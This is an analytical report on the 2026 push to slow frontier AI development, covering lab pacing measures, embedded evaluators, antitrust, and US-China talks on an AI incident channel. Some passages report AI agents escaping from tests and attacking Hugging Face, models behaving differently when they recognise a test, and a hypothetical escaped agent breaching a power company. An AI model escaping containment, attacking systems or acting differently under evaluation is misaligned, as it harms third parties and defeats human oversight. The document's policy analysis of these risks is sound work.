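- Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
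- Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, partly by waiving antitrust law.
- The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, to the extent that this is possible. Amodei described four levels of agreement. Vonk summarised the range as running from a ban on using AI for biological weapons to a speed limit on AI that builds AI. Amodei considered the strongest version unlikely.

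Evaluators come first because the later steps only work if someone can check compliance. If rivals trust the evaluators' reports, it would also be harder for a lab to gain an advantage by hiding new capabilities, which firms can do in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### How far democracies could slow down

In Amodei's plan, American labs would slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed. In a passage that Shultz quotes, he wrote that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes. If the labs slowed by more than that, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and run the same risks of losing control that American labs were trying to avoid. Even if China kept control of its AI, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

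Epoch AI estimates that American labs have a seven-month lead. If they worked at half speed while Chinese labs continued as before, the lead would disappear after 14 months. At three-quarters speed, it would last 28 months. Either way, American labs could delay their work by only seven months in total before losing the lead, well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

The true limit could be higher or lower. American labs' internal models are more advanced than the ones they sell, so the lead may be larger than published models suggest. Chinese labs also learn from American ones, and might slow down too if they had less to copy. But nobody can measure the lead precisely, and a government that overestimated it would discover the mistake only after falling behind.

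Amodei wanted to extend the United States' lead over China. He proposed denying China chips and chipmaking equipment, improving security at the labs, and stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones without permission. In November he backed three bills on the subject. Mowshowitz, often a critic of Anthropic, also supported them and agreed that the United States was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

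Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. He asked which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in models would become military domination. Manufacturing, energy and alliances also contribute to military power. If AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, he added, it was unclear why the United States should expect to control it.

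This objection matters because how dangerous it would be to fall behind determines how much risk is worth taking to stay ahead. Amodei's limit is sensible if a short Chinese lead would be decisive, but if the disadvantage would be temporary, democracies could reasonably slow down for longer than their lead.

### Replies from Washington, Beijing and Europe

Within days, Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefited China, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*. His objection applies better to an unlimited halt than to Amodei's plan, in which American labs would speed up again before China overtook them. Trump could still reasonably doubt that the labs would notice China catching up in time.

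David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, challenged the labs to slow down without waiting for an antitrust waiver. Each lab was indeed free to delay its own models, but a lab that did so alone would fall behind its competitors, which Amodei's proposal was meant to avoid. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, warned about concentrated power. If the largest labs wrote common standards, they could choose rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. Gomez runs one of those competitors, but this is a common concern about rules that an industry writes for itself.

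Chinese state media called the proposal an American containment strategy, according to Hsiao. The accusation had some basis, because Amodei wanted to preserve the American lead and restrict China's access to chips. That condition made a slowdown more acceptable in Washington but less acceptable in Beijing. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argued that China would never accept a pacing deal that kept it permanently in second place. He thought the United States would have to threaten to restrict trade to get an agreement that bound both sides. Trump and Xi met less than two weeks after the essay appeared.

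Shultz objected that Amodei had implied, without evidence, that people in China did not worry about losing control of AI. He also thought the head of a technology company should not make diplomatic recommendations that inflamed tensions with the country whose cooperation the United States most needed.

European governments said that halting AI was not an option, though Amodei had not asked for a halt. Their reply suggests that governments, especially those trying to catch up, can easily hear a request to slow down as a request to stop. The Europeans had little reason to protect an American lead, and slower progress at the frontier might have helped their own companies catch up.

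### Whether the labs were serving themselves

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors. It was preparing to go public, had made a profit in two consecutive quarters, and was telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Such a company could benefit if everyone slowed down, because its rivals would have less chance to overtake it.

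The model by Roussel and colleagues supports this suspicion, since in an unequal race the leader may prefer a pause while the laggard prefers to continue. It also makes Musk's and Altman's support more notable, because their companies were behind. Gibson reported that Altman told employees OpenAI was considering slowing development, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". But they risked little by agreeing in public, and refusing could have made them look reckless a few days after a safety researcher's resignation.

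Self-interest and real concern can coexist, and Amodei had helped research AI risks years before he founded Anthropic. What the labs gave up after the essay is better evidence of their sincerity than their motives for endorsing it.

Some critics thought Amodei had asked for too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought Amodei's September plan was like slowing to 50, when the only safe choice was to stop.

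### A White House accord on oversight

At the end of September, about two weeks after calling the slowdown a conspiracy, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary AI safety agreement with six companies. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as participants in the White House meeting.

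This was the closest the labs came to a joint response that autumn. Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google attended in person, and OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman. Amodei considered the accord's industry-wide recommendations similar to his own proposal for embedded evaluators.

However, the companies' main promises covered how they would check their models, not how fast they would build them. The accord created no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. At the same event, Trump backed building more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

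Trump had therefore responded to the alarm without accepting a slowdown. The talk hypothesis predicts this kind of agreement, which every rival signs without giving up its position. Outside audits could still be useful if companies let auditors publish their findings.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic kept its promise on evaluators about a month after the essay. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's and compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

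| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | Mid-November |
| Evaluators | Six METR staff, and others with less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Right to publish | METR can publish without a veto; the others have more limited rights | All four publish independently |
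| Company's control over reports | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

These arrangements meant giving up some secrecy and control. According to Vonk, Anthropic promised in its September essay and contract terms not to remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. He said the main weakness is that Anthropic chooses its evaluators and writes the contract. A company that dislikes a report could invite a different evaluator next time, which banks cannot do with their examiners.

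In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Governments and rivals would need this kind of information to enforce a limit on pace. Without a limit, the same information could encourage racing by showing rivals how much they might gain from automating their own research.

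Evaluators may find it harder to learn what staff think at OpenAI, which had dismissed three safety researchers weeks earlier in a dispute that involved contact with METR. Employees may therefore be careful about what they tell outsiders, even those with permission to ask.

OpenAI's move fits Amodei's theory that a lab can raise standards by setting an example. But in the meantime the White House accord had also called for outside audits, so OpenAI may have been responding to the government as much as to Anthropic.

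### Antitrust law

On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the owner of Musk's lab. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

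American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. An agreement to produce less is a classic example, because customers get fewer or worse products for their money. A company may decide by itself to delay a model, and may say publicly that others should do the same. The subscribers would have to show that the labs reached an agreement. The labs' conduct that autumn is weak evidence of one, since several of the defendants kept releasing new models.

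An agreement between labs to slow down might violate antitrust law even if its purpose were safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that it could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Labs that agreed to slow down because competition made AI dangerous would be making a similar argument.

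Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Altman was right about much of that work, because labs were already sharing information about vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, and each could admit evaluators without consulting the others. A shared limit on training or research is much closer to an agreement to produce less. The legal risk is a good reason for labs not to adopt such a limit privately, but it does not explain why a lab would not slow down alone.

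In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could let labs exclude competitors or keep prices high in the name of safety. Guidance would be safer for consumers but would protect the labs less, because even if regulators say they do not intend to sue over an arrangement, customers still can, and may win three times their losses.

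A law would avoid most of this problem, because companies that obey a government limit are not conspiring with each other. In his November essay, Amodei proposed federal legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and measures to pace frontier AI development.

### What the labs delayed and what they released

As of 5 December, there was no common limit on the pace of development. Individual labs had delayed some of their work, and Anthropic had given up the most.

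| Step | When | What it cost | Did rivals join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays Astra | Week before the essay | A later launch, by two months at most | No sign of it |
| Six companies sign the White House accord | End of September | Little | Yes |
| Anthropic admits METR staff | October | Some secrecy and control | OpenAI, a month later |
| OpenAI postpones its public offering | By November | Later access to public investors | No, Anthropic went ahead |
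| Anthropic holds back new models | By the end of November | Sales and faster research | No sign of it |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | November to January | At least six weeks | No sign of it |
| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait | Announced 30 November | Some research speed | No sign of it |

The delay applied to pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quoted Amodei's argument that a six-week delay was "very substantial" when American labs were rarely more than a few months apart. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new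 ones.

The 14-day wait is a more direct test of the pacing idea. After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait two weeks before using that model to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. He described the wait as an experiment and said it might become longer.

How much the wait slows research depends on how useful the new model is. If the new model would make research 20% faster, a 14-day wait would set researchers back a little over two days, because they could have done the same work with the new model in about 11.7 days. A 90-day wait would set them back 15 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the losses would be 7 and 45 days. A 14-day wait therefore has little effect on ordinary progress and more effect if self-improvement takes off, but it can never delay one generation of models by more than 14 days.

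Häggström found this offer so small that he revised his comparison and wrote that Amodei was proposing to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He imagined six more generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement took off. Waiting 14 days after each would add at most 12 weeks. That might be enough time to notice a serious problem, but not to do the year or two of research that Amodei had called for in September.

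Anthropic announced these measures 11 weeks after the essay and did not make them conditional on what other labs did. They required a sacrifice from Anthropic but were not coordination, because no rival had agreed to match them. A rival could even use the six weeks to catch up. The accord was a joint commitment but required a much smaller sacrifice.

Meanwhile, the labs continued to release frontier models. OpenAI had launched Astra by 9 November, when Anthropic compared its new model with it in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). By 18 November, OpenAI had also released an improved version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google had added another model to its new Gemini 4 family, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models. Labs had trained or planned many of these models before September,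 so the releases don't prove that their leaders were insincere in calling for a slowdown. But finished models were the easiest thing to hold back, and Anthropic paused general releases only after launching its new model.

OpenAI's decision to postpone its public offering is weak evidence of restraint. The decision delayed access to money that could have paid for more chips, but a company may also postpone a share sale if it expects a poor price. In December, Fortune reported that OpenAI's revenue growth rate was stagnating, which would have given it a commercial reason to wait. Postponing the offering did not require OpenAI to train or release models more slowly. Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for the slowdown, went ahead with its own offering.

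## Talks on AI between the United States and China

Any limit on the pace of AI development would need the support of both the American and Chinese governments, because nearly all frontier labs are in one country or the other. In late September 2026, two weeks after lab leaders called for a slowdown, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. By early December, there was no public sign that the next round of talks, promised for November, had taken place or that the channel was working.

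| Date | Occasion | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi meet in California | Agreement to hold government talks |
| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | One day of talks, with no joint statement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi meet in Lima | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| October 2025 | Trump and Xi meet in Busan | Xi names AI as a possible area of cooperation |
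| May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | AI becomes a subject for the two leaders |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Washington | Regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Understanding on military decisions, according to the US treasury secretary |

### Talks under Biden

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, two weeks after China signed the Bletchley declaration. They agreed that their governments would discuss the risks of advanced AI. Officials met six months later, on 14 May 2024, for one day in Geneva. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on Chinese technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round.

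The United States and China cooperated more easily at the United Nations. In 2024 each co-sponsored a nonbinding General Assembly resolution on AI that the other had proposed.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the most specific result of the talks under Biden. The United States had adopted the policy in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to match it. China therefore moved towards the American position, but it probably gave up little, because no government is known to have wanted AI to make that decision and neither country could inspect the other's command systems to check.

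### Contacts under Trump

The two governments held no further round of the Geneva talks in 2025. When Trump and Xi met in Busan that October, Xi listed AI, telecom fraud and infectious diseases among the subjects on which they could work together (Fortune, 2025).

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue between the two countries. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum run from Stanford University, American specialists described the promise of the new consultation channels as uncertain. Rivalry over AI continued around the visit. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentioned a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale"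 campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies.

By 24 July, Trump had reportedly said that he and Xi would discuss AI. China's foreign ministry responded that it was willing to carry out the leaders' "important consensus" on AI, according to 第一财经's *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026). The two governments were therefore already planning to discuss AI seven weeks before Amodei published his essay.

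### The September agreement

American and Chinese officials prepared for the Washington summit at trade talks in New York on 20 September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, and the two teams also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that China did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal and that the negotiators left chip export controls out of the talks.

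At the White House on 24 September, Xi asked for safeguards to keep AI "under human control", while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). By China's account, Xi told Trump they could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal agreement on AI. The agreement came out only late that night, in a White House fact sheet.

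ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both governments' texts. Both texts commit the countries to holding a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and establishing a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Neither text limits what a lab may build or how fast.

The Americans called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and the Chinese called it AI. Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). He uses it for AI in general, whereas researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". 羊城派's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry, when asked about the term,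 said it respected the American wording. The Chinese government still used "AI" in its own text. The different terms do little harm as long as both governments mean the same systems, but they could cause confusion if the channel is ever limited to the most advanced models.

The texts also differ on timing. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that it would take place in November. Both called it the next exchange because China counted the discussion in New York as the first, which the commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), described as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

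### What the governments left open

Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

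The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows why the definition matters. If the channel covers any serious loss of control, the United States would have to report a similar attack, even though the known victim was not Chinese. If it covers only threats to national security, as the United States proposed, officials could decide that such an attack was a private matter between two companies.

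*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out a more detailed agenda. The two countries would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that failed to report. A person close to the Chinese negotiators told 玉渊谭天 that time had been very short in September, so the governments had left specific questions for November. Penalties would make reporting obligatory, but there is no sign that the United States accepted the idea.

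The two governments also disagreed about where the dialogue should lead. China's foreign ministry called it an "important pathway" and wanted the UN to have a central role in governing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Trump said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Greer reportedly said the meeting had brought no specific new developments on AI.

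CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) similarly found no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. The two countries' armed forces also planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to 深圳新闻网's *中美八项成果共识，全球瞩目* (2026). An AI incident that looked like a military cyberattack might fall under either the AI channel or the military one, so officials would need to know in advance which to use.

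### Shenzhen

On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the November round would take place and whether senior officials would attend. A spokesperson would not give a date and suggested that the reporter ask the responsible Chinese department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

Bessent was more specific in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, and said the two countries would share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, and warned that there should be "no illusions" about the two countries' differences. The United States therefore aimed to make competition less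 dangerous without slowing it down.

The United States took two competitive steps in the days before the meeting. It tightened its rules on Chinese companies' remote access to chips on 16 November, and it had just signed an agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. A Chinese spokesperson, asked about that agreement, objected to "closed and exclusive" groups (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Xi appealed for cooperation on the eve of the meeting (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*).

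Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The mood was friendly, and Xi had greeted Trump at the airport, which he had never done before for a foreign leader, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). But they still disagreed about AI policy, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

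The only new result on AI that Bessent described afterwards concerned the armed forces. He told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. This is broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent was inconsistent about whether humans would take part in any military decision that AI makes or only in major operations. If the agreement covers only the launch of major operations, an officer could launch one and leave a drone to choose its own targets. Neither country could easily check what software the other's weapons use.

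There is no public evidence that officials held a separate AI round in Shenzhen or elsewhere that month. A photo caption in 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the dialogue as due in November. Officials may have met without saying so, or the White House may consider that the leaders' own conversation met its deadline. The governments also created a Board of Trade that year to manage tariff cuts, and China's commerce ministry did announce that board's meeting, held by video on 13 November.

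The channel's status is just as unclear. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to establish it, but did not say that anyone had used or tested it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which gives officials another deadline.

### Chinese warnings about loss of control

Senior Chinese officials had expressed concern about AI before 2026. In April 2025 Xi told members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems to give early warning and respond to emergencies.

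Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, went further in a November essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk used in an outlet this authoritative, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

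Party leaders use Qiushi to explain official thinking, so its editors are unlikely to have published such a warning against the leaders' wishes. The essay is therefore better evidence of what Chinese elites think than a statement by a Chinese scientist would be. This matters for coordination because American officials who assume that China sees no danger will expect it to race whatever the United States does.

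But a journal can publish a warning without the government changing its plans. China's AI Plus programme still aims to spread AI throughout the economy. The essay also supports China's argument for global governance, so its authors could both believe in the danger and find it diplomatically useful. Chinese limits on domestic labs, especially any that delayed a model, would be much stronger evidence of alarm.

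### What specialists hoped for

At a Brookings Institution discussion on 6 October, three specialists suggested modest goals. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", in which each side would start by sharing limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and share more over time. That would avoid a long negotiation over what each must disclose. He also thought official talks mattered because Chinese participants need approval from the top before they can engage.

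Sheehan told the same audience that technical exchanges could improve safety without either country accepting binding limits. He said the exchanges could cover tests for loss of control, models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and sandboxes, the closed environments in which labs run risky experiments. American and Chinese labs would benefit from better sandboxes, and sharing a way to contain a model gives away less than sharing a way to make it more capable. But the two kinds of knowledge overlap, because a good test for a dangerous ability can also show researchers how to improve that ability.

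China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now. He said the United States and China see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. He preferred to start with standards and guidelines.

China's progress could also affect the talks. The same article cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind American ones on test scores in early October, compared with 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Scores bunch together as models approach the maximum on a test, so these figures probably understate the real gap. If the gap is still closing, China has less reason to see an agreement as a way to keep it in second place, but the United States has less room to be cautious without losing its lead.

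### Comparison with the 1963 hotline

Several commentators compared the incident channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American government needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments signed an agreement in June 1963 to set up a direct link, which was working by the end of August. It carried written messages, because leaders might misunderstand each other or speak too hastily in a live conversation. Operators staffed it around the clock and sent test messages every hour.

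The hotline proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why the United States had sent them, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake the rescue for an attack.

An AI channel could do the same for an escaped agent. If a model from an American lab broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Chinese officials would see an attack from American servers and might retaliate before learning it was an accident. A quick warning could prevent that and give the company technical details to help it stop the agent. The channel would be valuable even if the two countries never agreed on anything else.

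The hotline did not slow the arms race. The Soviet Union had about 100 intercontinental missiles in 1963 and more than 1,000 by the end of 1969. A warning about an incident reveals little about how fast a lab is training its next model, so the AI channel would not give rivals the information they need to coordinate the pace of AI development. It might still build some of the trust that joint restraint requires if governments reported their own failures honestly.

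Several differences make the AI channel harder to operate than the hotline.

- American and Soviet leaders controlled their own missiles, whereas private companies run most frontier models. The US government cannot report an incident that a lab has not disclosed. The reporting deadlines in California's and New York's laws, 15 days and 72 hours, are too slow for an attack in progress. China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours since November 2025, so its officials may learn of an incident sooner.
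- A missile launch is easy to recognise, but an AI agent's attack may look like ordinary hacking. A government could also describe a deliberate attack as an accident, and its rival would have trouble disproving it.
- Reporting an incident reveals a weakness. A country that thinks it is in a race may prefer to say nothing and hope that nobody traces the attack.

The better precedent may be a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. Unlike the 1963 hotline agreement, it defined what to report. Negotiators took eight years to get from the first agreement to the second, whereas AI labs now release several new models a year.

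A link also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. Kelly and colleagues recommend in their title that the two governments develop "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. Frequent test messages, like those on the 1963 hotline, would be an easy way to start that habit.

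### Why the governments agreed

Personal diplomacy between leaders best explains the September agreement. Every result in the table came from a meeting between presidents, except the Geneva talks, which two presidents had ordered. Trump and Xi planned four meetings in eight months and needed something to announce. Talks on AI were an easy choice because they required no concession. Leaders did not need a scare to promise a dialogue, since Biden and Xi had agreed in 2023 to hold similar talks, long before AI agents began attacking real companies.

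Alarm better explains the incident channel, which Biden and Xi had not proposed. Bessent suggested it after a summer in which several labs disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests. According to The Express Tribune, he wanted future talks to cover uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. The alarm that mattered was mostly among officials and experts. In American polls, public concern about the pace of AI had hardly changed since February.

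Trade bargaining explains who negotiated and where, but there is little evidence that either side made a trade concession to get the AI agreement. The negotiators had left out chips, the trade issue most closely tied to AI. China's list of summit results put AI between drug enforcement and a loan of giant pandas, and the White House's list included tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of American coal. Those deals may have created enough goodwill for talks on AI without being part of a direct exchange.

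Neither government gave up anything that would slow its labs, which fits the talk hypothesis. The United States also kept competing while it negotiated, tightening chip controls four weeks before Biden and Xi met in California, two weeks after they met in Lima and three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the latest controls threatened the improvement in relations. The trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, AI talks that began as part of trade negotiations could end too.
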